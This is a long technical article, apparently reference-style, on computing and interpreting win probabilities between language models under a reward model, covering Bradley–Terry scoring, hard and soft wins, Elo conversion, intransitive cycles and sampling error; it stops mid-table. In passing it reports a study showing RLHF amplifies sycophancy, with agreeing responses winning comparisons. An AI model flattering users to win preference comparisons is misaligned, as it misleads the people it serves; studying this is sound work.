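# Win probability between two language models under a reward model

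## What a win probability under a reward model is and how it is computed

The win probability between two language models under a reward model is the chance that one model's answer to a prompt scores higher than the other's. Both models answer the same prompts, and the reward model, which is trained separately, scores every answer. A win probability of 50% means that neither model has an advantage. Researchers use win probability to check whether a round of training has improved a model, by comparing it with its earlier version, and to rank many models without asking people to read thousands of answers.

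A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a prompt, and a sampling program draws from them, so two runs on the same prompt usually differ. How much they differ depends on settings such as the temperature, which controls how often the program picks less likely words. A language model together with fixed sampling settings is a *generator*, and a win probability compares two generators. Papers on reinforcement learning call a generator a policy.

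### Where the scores come from

A *reward model* does the scoring. It is usually trained on human comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's 2026 textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes the standard construction. Developers attach a small linear layer to an existing language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number $r(x,y)$, the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$.

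A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links these numbers to the human choices. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

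$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all comparisons, where $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected. A comparison in which the chosen response scores 2 points higher adds only 0.13 to this loss. If it scores 2 points lower, the comparison adds 2.13.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, distinguish two uses of the Bradley-Terry formula. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, each language model is a player with one score, and more than 1.7 million comparisons cover 130 models. In reward modelling, the player is a prompt together with a response, and a typical player has a single match. One match is too few to estimate a score, so a neural network has to predict it from the text. According to Sun and colleagues,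 the formula assumes that each response has one fixed value for its prompt, that every annotator adds a personal bias to that value, and that the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution.

Rewards enter both the formula and the loss only as differences between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training language models from comparisons, states that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Training therefore doesn't determine how rewards compare across prompts, so a reward of 6.8 for a piece of code and a reward of −1.2 for a poem do not show that the code is the better response.

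The offsets between prompts are large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, scored a set of human-rated responses with six reward models and found that 34% to 64% of the variance in scores lay between prompts, while practically none of the variance in the human ratings did. Score differences between prompts can still carry some information. On another set, where the human ratings did vary by prompt, they kept the top-scoring 30% of the whole pool, and subtracting a baseline for each prompt first made the selection worse by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six reward models had been trained on ratings of single responses, which ties scores to an absolute level. A win probability avoids the problem of offsets because it only subtracts rewards on the same prompt.

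### Definition and procedure

Let $x$ be a prompt from some distribution of prompts, $a$ a response to it from generator A, and $b$ a response to it from generator B. The win probability of A over B is

$$W(A,B)=\mathbb{E}_{x,a,b}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{r(x,a)>r(x,b)\}+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x,a)=r(x,b)\}\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and responses. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) define the quantity this way in *Faster WIND*. Counting a tie as half a win makes $W(A,B)$ and $W(B,A)$ add up to 1, so a generator compared with itself gets exactly 50%. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *CHARM* that ties under a reward model are rare unless the two responses are identical.

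Researchers cannot average over every possible prompt and response, so they estimate the win probability from a sample. This estimate is called the *win rate*.

1. Choose the prompts. Zhu and colleagues used the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, a public test set for chatbots. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) used 200 held-out prompts for each configuration.
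2. Fix the sampling settings of each generator: the temperature, any cut-off for unlikely words, and the maximum length of a response. A response that hits the length limit breaks off mid-sentence, and the reward model scores it in that state.
3. Draw one response from each generator to each prompt.
4. Score every response with the reward model, which reads it together with its prompt.
5. Subtract the two rewards on each prompt to get the *margin*, $m_i = r(x_i,a_i)-r(x_i,b_i)$.
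6. Count 1 for a positive margin, 0 for a negative one and ½ for zero.
7. Average the counts.

If A outscores B on 130 of 200 prompts and there are no ties, A's win rate is 65%, with a sampling error that depends on the number of prompts and responses.

Computing win rates takes little compute because the reward model scores each response separately. Zhu and colleagues scored the AlpacaEval responses of 24 language models, and the resulting 19,320 scores are enough to compute a win rate for each of the 276 pairs of models. A method that compares two responses side by side would need 222,180 comparisons for the same pairs.

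The win probability depends on the two language models, the prompts, the sampling settings, the reward model, and the rule in step 6 that turns a margin into a result. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) describes win rates in general with a similar list: a distribution of prompts, two generators, and a preference classifier, which is anything that gives the probability that one response beats another on a given prompt. Here the reward model and the scoring rule together serve as the classifier.

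People often forget that sampling settings can change the result. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared models by crowdworkers' votes and got ratings that were closer together than in the company's earlier work. The main difference was that they had stopped using top-p sampling, which restricts each draw to the most likely words, though they thought a change in the crowdworkers might also have contributed. They dropped it because their trained models gave better-liked responses without it.

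### Hard wins and soft wins

The rule in step 6 uses only the sign of the margin. A comparison scored this way is a *hard win*, and $W(A,B)$ as defined above is an average of hard wins. A *soft win* instead replaces the 1 or 0 with $\sigma(m_i)$, the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model implies for that pair. Zhu and colleagues use the soft form in their formula for a reward model's win rate, averaging $\sigma(m_i)$ over all prompts.

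The two rules can name different winners. Take five prompts with these margins:

| Prompt | Margin | Hard win | Soft win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | 1 | 0.550 |
| 2 | +0.1 | 1 | 0.525 |
| 3 | +0.3 | 1 | 0.574 |
| 4 | −2.0 | 0 | 0.119 |
| 5 | +0.1 | 1 | 0.525 |
| Average | −0.26 | 80% | 46% |

Generator A wins four prompts narrowly and loses one badly. It is far ahead by hard wins, slightly behind by soft wins, and also behind by mean margin. All three figures are correct, but they treat margins differently. The hard rule counts how often A wins and ignores the margins. The soft rule accounts for the size of each margin, but only up to a point, because a loss can't count for less than 0. The mean margin has no such floor, so one terrible response can outweigh any number of small wins.

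For the same reason, the soft win rate and the mean margin can also disagree. Nine margins of +3 and one of −40 give a soft win rate of 86% and a mean margin of −1.3. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general construction in which responses that agree with the user beat the others with probability arbitrarily close to 1 but have a lower average reward.

A weakness of soft wins is that, unlike hard wins, they depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward in the example by ten leaves the hard win rate at 80% but raises the soft win rate from 46% to 66%, which puts A ahead on both. Reward models differ arbitrarily in scale, so *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) measures margins in units of each reward model's own standard deviation.

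In principle, Bradley–Terry training fixes the unit of the reward score, so a margin of 1 should mean that 73% of annotators would pick the higher-scoring response. Bai and colleagues checked this for their own reward models. One trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the logistic curve very closely. Another, trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, was slightly under-confident, so annotators agreed with it more often than its margins implied. Both results hold for responses like those in the training data. Soft wins make sense when the reward model being used has been checked in this way. Otherwise the hard rule is the safer default, and the mean margin is worth reporting alongside it, because a win rate above 50% with a negative mean margin suggests many small wins and a few large losses.

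Other rules are also in circulation. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* estimates the win rate of a model after reinforcement learning over its earlier version without counting any comparisons. It takes the difference $\Delta$ between their mean rewards and computes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are the variances of the two sets of rewards. The formula assumes bell-shaped rewards. It also treats the two generators' scores as unrelated, although responses to one prompt share that prompt's offset, and the offset cancels in a real margin. Suppose half of each variance comes from such shared offsets. Then the denominator is too large by a factor of about 1.4, and a true win probability of 84% shows up as 76%.

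### Quantities that are easy to confuse with it

The Bradley–Terry probability for a pair of responses is the predicted share of annotators who would choose A's response. If the reward model is well calibrated, a margin of +0.1 means that about 52 of 100 annotators should choose A's response. The hard rule counts the same pair as a full win for A. A can therefore have a hard win rate of 80% even if annotators would be almost evenly split on every prompt it won, as in the five-margin example.

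Many published win rates come from a *judge*, a general language model instructed to say which of two responses is better, or to grade them. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt from the chatbot test MT-Bench. It instructs the model to compare the two answers, give a short explanation, and finish with a code for the first assistant, the second, or a tie. The model gets no extra training and outputs words, so it usually gives no margin. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge for its win rates on summaries and dialogue.

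When a judge reads two responses together, their order can affect its choice. Reward models avoid this problem because they score each response separately. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) handles the order effect by having the judge compare each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. Grading responses one at a time also removes the effect but brings back ties. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two Claude models grade each response ten times with a single digit. Even after the ten grades were averaged, one judge gave both responses the same score in 27% of same-prompt pairs, and the other did so in 36%.

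Researchers who store a reward model's weights themselves can also keep using it, whereas a provider can withdraw a hosted judge. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) evaluates trained models on the same 500 prompts by their mean reward under a reward model that it treats as the truth, and by their win rate against the starting model according to a GPT judge. The provider withdrew the judge before the work was complete, and one of the compared models was evaluated by a different judge from the rest.

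*RightDiff* (2026) sorts current scorers into prompted judges, scalar reward models and generative reward models. A generative reward model is trained for the task, like a scalar one, but writes out an assessment before giving a preference, like a prompted judge. From here on, "reward model" means the scalar kind, because computing the margin requires a number for each response.

Reward models and judges are both meant to predict human votes. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads two anonymous answers and picks one or declares a tie, so the prompts and voters depend on who visits the site. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took 16,038 such votes on 20 language models and had each reward model score the same pairs of responses. Each reward model's scores give a table of win rates between the 20 language models. The researchers could compare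 this table with the one from the votes, and the two may differ.

### Conversion to Elo scores

Leaderboards often report Elo scores, a rating system from chess, instead of win probabilities. A difference of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. For two generators with Elo scores $E_A$ and $E_B$,

$$W(A,B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_A-E_B)/400}}, \qquad E_A-E_B = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{W(A,B)}{1-W(A,B)}.$$

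A win probability of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, 76% to 200 and 91% to 400. At 100% the formula gives an infinite lead, so a generator that wins every comparison in a sample has no finite Elo score from that sample alone. When a leaderboard fits scores to many generators at once, the win probability implied by two generators' scores can differ from the observed win rate between them.

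Elo is the Bradley–Terry model with one score per generator and a different unit. One unit on the logistic scale equals $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, Elo points. Bai and colleagues used this factor to convert between the scores of their reward model, which they called a preference model, and Elo scores from crowdworkers' votes. Their printed formula for the win fraction has no minus sign in the exponent, so the Elo difference must be the opponent's score minus one's own. They wrote that win fractions, Elo scores and preference-model scores are conceptually interchangeable, and that they kept separate names only to show whether a number came from people or from the model.

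Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win probability and the reward margin for a single pair of responses convert to the same Elo difference. Over many prompts, the average win probability and the average margin do not, because averaging the margins and then applying the logistic function gives a different result from applying the function first and then averaging. In the five-margin example, the hard win rate of 80% converts to a 241-point Elo lead for A, while the soft win rate converts to a 29-point deficit and the mean margin, at 174 points per unit, to a 45-point deficit.

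## What the mathematics says about win probability as a measure of a gap

In the five-margin example, A was ahead by hard wins but behind by soft wins and mean margin. Mathematics can show which of these measures follow from preference data and what each one leaves out, but not which result is right, because the measures quantify different things.

### The Zhang–Ranganath theorem

Zhang and Ranganath define an evaluation as any rule that returns one number for a generator, given an opponent, a distribution of prompts and a preference classifier. They looked for every evaluation that relies only on preference comparisons and meets two requirements.

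The first condition, *preference-consistency*, concerns the case where there is one prompt and each generator has only one possible response. The number must then rise with the probability that people prefer the generator's response to the opponent's. For example, a response that 70% of annotators prefer to the opponent's must score higher than one that 60% prefer.

*Prevalence-consistency* requires a mixture's score to be the weighted average of the scores of its parts, so that each response counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If a generator behaves like generator 1 on 30% of its draws and like generator 2 on the other 70%, its score must be 0.3 times the score of generator 1 plus 0.7 times the score of generator 2. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

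The proof takes a generator apart. Any generator with a finite number of responses is a mixture of generators that each give only one response, and the same is true of the opponent and the prompts. Applying prevalence-consistency repeatedly splits the score into a weighted sum, with one term for each combination of a prompt, a response and an opposing response. The weight of each term is the probability of that combination. Preference-consistency then fixes the term itself, which must be an increasing function $h$ of the preference probability. The score is therefore

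$$\mathbb{E}_{x,a,b}\Big[h\big(P(a \succ b \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win probability. For example, if 30% of a generator's responses have a 90% preference probability and the rest have a 40% preference probability, its win probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, or 55%.

The theorem excludes some common measures, including ranking accuracy, which is how often a language model assigns a higher probability to the better of two stored responses. Ranking accuracy violates prevalence-consistency because the model may almost never produce either response.

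It does not exclude mean reward, because $h$ is a free choice. If $h$ turns a probability into log-odds, and people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, then $h(P(a \succ b \mid x))$ is the margin, and the score is the mean margin. Zhang and Ranganath point this out, and add that real preferences need not follow Bradley–Terry. They also show that if preferences do follow it, a generator that always gives a highest-reward response is the best possible one for every choice of $h$. Changing $h$ can still reverse the ranking of two imperfect generators, as it did in the example with nine small wins and one huge loss.

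Hard wins meet both of the theorem's conditions only if the reward model itself is the preference classifier and its choices are treated as certain. Otherwise, the hard rule breaks preference-consistency, because it turns every preference probability above 50% into a 1 and so is not a strictly increasing function. Soft wins meet both conditions whenever the reward model's probabilities are the ones of interest.

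Prevalence-consistency is also more restrictive than it looks, because it rules out any measure that gives extra weight to the worst 1% of responses or requires a minimum standard on every type of prompt. A developer of a medical chatbot might want such a measure.

Most importantly, the theorem concerns the true preference distribution. Replacing it with a learned reward model gives a valid win probability for the reward model's preferences, but the theorem does not guarantee that people share them. If the reward model favours longer answers regardless of quality, the win probability will measure how often one language model's answers are longer than the other's.

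### Invariance to rescaling

A hard win depends only on which of two rewards is larger. Let $f_x$ be any strictly increasing function, possibly a different one for each prompt. Then

$$f_x(r(x,a)) > f_x(r(x,b)) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad r(x,a) > r(x,b),$$

so replacing $r$ with $f_x(r)$ leaves every hard win, and therefore $W(A,B)$, unchanged. Doubling all rewards has no effect, and neither does squeezing them into the range from 0 to 1.

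Transforming the rewards can change the soft win probability and the mean margin, even if the order of the responses stays the same. Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0 on one prompt, while A scores 4 and B scores 6 on another. A's hard win probability is 50%, but its soft win probability is 43% and its mean margin is −0.5, so B is ahead on both of those measures. Some developers pass rewards through the logistic function to get scores between 0 and 1. Here, that changes the margins to +0.231 and −0.016. The hard win probability is still 50%, but the soft one rises to 53% and the mean margin to +0.11, which puts A ahead on both.

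This invariance is the main practical argument for hard wins when several reward models are involved. Comparing a mean margin of 0.8 under one reward model with a mean margin of 3.1 under another requires knowing both scales. A hard win rate of 65% means under either reward model that A outscored B on 65 of 100 prompts. The invariance also suits how people use reward models. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model meant for choosing between responses only needs to order them correctly, so learning the reward up to an increasing transformation is enough.

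Invariance also limits how much a reward model's errors can change a win probability. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures a reward model's error by how often it orders two responses differently from the true reward. A tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half an error. If the error is 5% over the pairs in a comparison, the hard win probabilities under the reward model and the true reward can differ by at most 5 percentage points, and by less if the errors partly cancel. Mean reward has no such limit, since the few misordered pairs could have enormous reward differences. Sriraman and Block prove that a small ordering error does not guarantee a small loss in expected reward.

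The price of invariance is that correcting a comma and correcting a lethal drug dose each add one win.

### Win probability and the mean margin

With an assumption about the shape of the margins, the two measures can be linked exactly. If margins follow a normal distribution with mean $d$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$W(A,B)=P(m>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right).$$

The win probability therefore depends on the mean margin relative to the spread of the margins, $s$. A mean margin of 0.5 gives 69% when $s = 1$ but only 55% when $s = 4$. *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* (Demler and Demler, 2023), a paper on clinical trials, gives the formula for two independent scores, where $s^2$ is the sum of their variances. For two generators answering the same prompts, $s$ has to be the standard deviation of the margins themselves.

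| $d/s$ | Win probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 97.7% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The spread $s$ has two sources. A's lead varies from prompt to prompt, and the responses to any one prompt vary between draws. Training can raise a win probability by reducing this spread without improving the average response. With $d$ fixed at 0.5, halving $s$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the win probability from 69% to 84%.

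Random error in the reward model can lower the win probability even when the gap stays the same. Suppose the mean margin $d$ and the standard deviation $s$ are both 1, which gives a win probability of 84%. If a second reward model adds independent noise to each margin, also with a standard deviation of 1, the spread becomes $\sqrt{2}$ and the win probability falls to 76%. Hard win rates are comparable across reward models with different scales, but not necessarily across those with different amounts of noise, because a lower win rate may come from a noisier reward model rather than a smaller gap.

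The table also shows *saturation*. Raising $d/s$ from 0 to 1 adds 34 points to the win probability, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds about 2. This makes strong generators hard to tell apart when researchers compare them with an old, weak baseline. If generator C leads the baseline by 2 standard deviations and generator D leads it by 3, their win probabilities are 97.7% and 99.9%, which look almost equal. Yet D beats C 84% of the time if the margins between them are also normal with $s = 1$. Similarly, a generator with a win probability near 0 can get much worse without that number changing much. Comparing C and D directly, or choosing a stronger baseline, avoids the problem.

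Real margins are often skewed, and then the formula can give the wrong winner. For any continuous distribution, $W(A,B)$ exceeds 50% exactly when the *median* margin is positive. In the five-margin example, the median was +0.1 and the mean was −0.26, which is why hard wins and mean margin gave different winners. A normal distribution has equal mean and median, so the two measures always give the same winner.

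### The probability of superiority

Statisticians have used win probability for decades under other names. In 1947, Mann and Whitney studied the probability that a random observation from one group exceeds a random one from another. Later writers called it the probability of superiority or the common language effect size. It is easy to explain to non-specialists. For example, a random man is taller than a random woman about 92% of the time.

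*Success-Odds* (Brunner, 2020) compares two medical treatments by the odds $W/(1-W)$, where $W$ is the probability of superiority with ties counted as half, as in $W(A,B)$. An Elo difference expresses the same odds. Demler and Demler note that the probability of superiority also equals the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here, the score is the reward and the groups are A's responses and B's responses.

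One important difference is that the Mann–Whitney comparison pairs every member of one group with every member of the other, whereas a win probability between generators pairs only responses to the same prompt. *Who's Winning?* (2026) discusses this distinction for clinical trials. Ideally, a trial would report how often a patient does better on the treatment than the same patient would have done without it. But each patient is either treated or not, so researchers compare different patients instead, which can give a different probability. This problem is called Hand's paradox.

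Language models do not have this limitation, because both can answer the same prompt. Pairing responses by prompt matters a great deal when rewards contain large prompt-specific offsets. Suppose A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's on each of 100 prompts, and the offsets of any two prompts differ by more than 0.1. A wins 100% of comparisons when responses are paired by prompt. It wins only 50.5% when every response of A is compared with every response of B, which is what computing a win rate from two unpaired lists of rewards does.

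### Cycles

A reward model puts the responses to a prompt in a single order, so if it scores $y_1$ above $y_2$ and $y_2$ above $y_3$, it must score $y_1$ above $y_3$. Win probabilities between generators need not be transitive in this way.

Take one prompt and three generators, each with three equally likely responses:

| Generator | Rewards | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
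| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

There are nine equally likely pairings of a response from A with one from B. A's response scored 9 beats all three of B's, and its 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, so A wins five of the nine. B also wins five of nine against C, three with its 8 and two with its 6. C wins five of nine against A, two each with its 7 and 5 and one with its 3. Each generator in the cycle beats the next with probability 5/9, or about 56%, so none of them is best.

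*Intransitive Machines* (2018) explains the puzzle with sets of sticks. "Longer than" is transitive for single sticks, but "longer more often than" can form a cycle among sets of sticks. Means never form cycles, because each generator's mean is a single number. The three means are equal in this example, but a cycle does not require that. Changing A's 9 to a 12 raises its mean to 6, the highest of the three, and C still beats A 5 times out of 9.

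The Bradley–Terry model with one score per generator does not allow cycles. It multiplies odds, so if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds of A beating C must be 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, a win probability of about 78%, as Zhang and Ranganath note. In the cycle above, the same rule would predict that A beats C 61% of the time, but it wins only 44%. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that exact Bradley–Terry scores exist only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. In this cycle they sum to 0.67. A leaderboard that fitted Elo scores to these three generators would give them equal scores and predict 50% for every pair.

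Demler and Demler collect the known limits on how strong a cycle can be when scores are independent. In a cycle of three, at least one win probability must be 61.8% or lower, and in a cycle of any length at least one must be 75% or lower. These limits apply to generators on a single prompt, where the responses are drawn independently. Across several prompts, cycles can be stronger. Suppose the reward model ranks the generators A, B, C on one prompt, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three prompts, or 67% of the time. No cycle of three can be stronger than this, because at most two of its three links can hold on any one prompt. So if A beats B and B beats C at least 75% of the time each, C cannot be ahead of A.

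If the margin between every pair of generators has a symmetric distribution, such as a normal one, the win probability always favours the generator with the higher mean reward. Win probabilities then cannot form a cycle, because the mean rewards rank the generators in order. Cycles require skewed margins, which arise when generators are good at different prompts or when one of them occasionally fails badly.

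There is little evidence of cycles in real data. Demler and Demler found one between the four arms of a clinical trial with almost 26,000 patients, but its win probabilities ranged from 50.0% to 50.9%, which chance could easily produce. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports cycles among language models on AlpacaEval, using triplets such as GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Claude 3 Sonnet, but it used a prompted judge and looked for cycles on individual instructions. A judge that compares responses in pairs can prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, which a scalar reward model can't do with three fixed responses. The result therefore provides little evidence of how often reward-model win rates form cycles.

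A common remedy is to compare every generator with the same baseline, which gives each one a single number and so always produces a ranking. *Nonparametric MANOVA in Mann-Whitney effects* (2017) proposes the equivalent for statistical groups, a shared reference distribution. However, the ranking depends on the baseline. In the example above, C ranks first against baseline A, A against baseline B, and B against baseline C.

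*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) describes a kind of utility from decision theory that allows cycles. Peter Fishburn introduced it in 1982. It assigns a number to each pair of lotteries instead of to each lottery. The number is linear in both lotteries, and swapping them changes its sign. Win probability minus one half has both properties. With this kind of utility, some mixture of the available options is always unbeaten, even when the options form a cycle. For example, a generator that picks A, B or C at random for each response gets exactly 50% against each of them.

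### Win probability or mean reward

The case for win probability starts with the data, since annotators report which response they prefer but not by how much. Sriraman and Block doubt that a true numerical reward exists when people only supply comparisons, and they regard expected reward as a somewhat artificial construct. A reward model does produce numerical scores, but their sizes come partly from the Bradley–Terry assumption.

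Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that uses only which answer is preferred, not by how much, can always find the model its developer would most prefer. In their example, model B improves the wording of two answers, each worth 0.2 to the developer, while model A corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100. B wins on two of the three prompts even though A is far better overall.

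This doesn't justify using the mean of an ordinary reward model, however. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose the correctly spelled answer over the misspelled one, and the safe medical answer over the dangerous one. Bradley–Terry training infers the margin from the share of people who choose each response, so it would give both improvements about the same margin. The mean margin from such a model is an average of log-odds, which measures how widely people agree more than how much is at stake.

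They propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better response. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and annotators reported that giving an amount took only about 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. That test favours the first model, which was trained on the kind of data being predicted, and nobody paid the amounts they gave. Still, the result suggests that people can express the strength of their preferences and that ordinary comparisons lose much of that information.

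The case for the mean is stronger where a score has a direct meaning. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) rank robot controllers by the fraction of a task each completes. In one constructed example, the controller they treat as the best completes 80% or 90% of the task, with equal probability. Another completes all of it 70% of the time and none of it otherwise. The means are 0.85 and 0.70, but the second controller wins 70% of comparisons. More data does not fix this. In six simulations with 1,000 comparisons each, a Bradley–Terry ranking with a correction for sampling error gave the wrong order for the means with high confidence five times and was inconclusive once. Badithela and colleagues see more value in comparisons for chatbots, whose quality nobody can measure directly.

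But the erratic controller is not worse for every purpose. If a half-finished task is useless, it succeeds 70% of the time and the steady one never does. An absolute threshold captures this by counting how often a score reaches a fixed level:

| Measure | Question it answers | Steady controller | Erratic controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | Which one does better more often? | 30% | 70% |
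| Mean score | Which one achieves more on average? | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Share reaching 0.5 | Which one is more often acceptable? | 100% | 70% |
| Share reaching 1.0 | Which one more often finishes? | 0% | 70% |

A threshold requires scores that mean the same thing on every prompt, which Bradley–Terry training does not provide. Thresholds make sense for test results or for reward models trained on absolute ratings. Mean margins avoid the problem of differences in score offset between prompts, but they still require margins of the same size to matter equally on every prompt. Hard win probability does not require scores or margins to be comparable across prompts.

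The choice stops mattering when every score is either 0 or 1, as when a program passes or fails its tests. If A passes with probability $p_A$ and B with probability $p_B$, then counting ties as half gives

$$W(A,B)=\frac12+\frac{p_A-p_B}{2}.$$

If two generators have pass rates of 60% and 40%, the first has a win probability of 60%. The generator with the higher pass rate also has the higher mean.

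## Sampling error: how many prompts and responses an estimate needs

Two researchers who compare the same two language models under the same reward model will usually get different win rates, because they draw different prompts and responses. The standard error is the standard deviation of the win rate over many repetitions of the whole procedure. It measures how far a win rate typically falls from the win probability it estimates, so it determines how small a lead a sample can detect.

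### One response per generator per prompt

Suppose the $N$ prompts are independent draws from the prompt distribution, each generator answers every prompt once, and there are no ties. Each comparison is then 1 with probability $W$ and 0 with probability $1-W$, so its variance is

$$W(1-W)^2+(1-W)W^2 = W(1-W).$$

Averaging $N$ independent comparisons divides the variance by $N$, which gives

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{N}}.$$

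In practice, the observed win rate replaces the unknown $W$. The formula holds even if A nearly always wins on some prompts and nearly always loses on others, because each comparison uses a freshly drawn prompt.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a win rate of 55% has a standard error of 1.75 points, so the interval is 55% plus or minus 3.4 points, or 51.6% to 58.4%. For the generator that won 130 of 200 comparisons, the interval is 65% plus or minus 6.6 points.

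The standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. When the win probability is near 50%, a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 2 points requires $1.96^2 \times 0.25 / 0.02^2$, or about 2,400 prompts, and a half-width of 1 point requires about 9,600.

| Points | Prompts for a half-width of this size | Prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a lead of this size |
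|---|---|---|
| 5 | 385 | 780 |
| 3 | 1,070 | 2,180 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 19,600 |

The last column is about twice the middle one. If A's true lead over 50% equals the half-width, the observed lead is equally likely to fall above or below the half-width, so the interval excludes 50% only about half the time. A researcher who expects a win probability of 52% and has 805 prompts will probably get an interval that includes 50%.

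An interval that is narrow in percentage points can be wide in Elo. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 55% converts to an Elo lead of 35, with an interval from 11 to 59. At a win rate of 95%, the interval extends only 1.5 percentage points on either side, but in Elo it runs from about 463 to 576. This is another disadvantage of comparing strong generators with a weak baseline.

Because the hard rule ignores the size of the margins, it can also need more prompts to detect a lead. If margins are normally distributed and A's lead is small, detecting it takes about 57% more prompts with hard wins than with the mean margin. A few very large margins can reverse this, because they increase the standard error of the mean but each counts as only one win under the hard rule. The standard error of the soft win rate is the standard deviation of the values $\sigma(m_i)$ divided by $\sqrt N$. It is usually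 smaller than for hard wins, but soft win rates also tend to be closer to 50%, so a smaller standard error does not by itself make a lead easier to detect.

### Variation between prompts and within prompts

Drawing several responses to each prompt can reduce the standard error, but only down to a floor. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that A wins on prompt $x$, so that $W$ is the average of $p(x)$ over prompts. The variance of a single comparison splits into

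$$W(1-W)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x[p(x)]}_{V_b}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x))]}_{V_w}.$$

As with the spread of the margins, $V_b$ comes from differences between prompts and $V_w$ from differences between responses to the same prompt. If A always wins on 55% of prompts and always loses on the rest, all the variance is between prompts, and sampling a second response to the same prompt adds no information. If A has a 55% chance of winning on every prompt, all the variance is within prompts.

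With $k$ responses from each generator to prompt $x_i$, the all-pairs estimator compares each of A's responses with each of B's:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}h(a_{ij},b_{il}),$$

where $h$ is the hard-win score of a pair: 1, 0 or ½. The win rate is the average of $\hat p_i$ over prompts. The extra comparisons cost almost nothing, because each of the $2k$ responses still needs only one score.

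The $k^2$ comparisons carry less information than $k^2$ separate pairs of responses, since one unusually good response from A beats all of B's. Matching each response from A with a different one from B gives $k$ independent comparisons and reduces the within-prompt part to $V_w/k$. Comparing all pairs never gives a higher variance. If both generators' rewards on a prompt follow the same continuous distribution, the all-pairs estimator multiplies the within-prompt variance by $(2k+1)/(3k^2)$. At $k=4$ this factor is 0.19, compared with 0.25 for four separate pairs and 0.06 for sixteen independent comparisons.

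Neither method touches $V_b$. Unlimited responses would reveal the exact value of $p(x)$ on every prompt in the sample, but nothing about the prompts that the researcher did not draw. Take $W = 55\%$, $N = 500$ and $V_b = 0.05$, which leaves $V_w = 0.1975$. Using the factor above as an approximation, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Responses per generator per prompt | Separate pairs | All pairs |
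|---|---|---|
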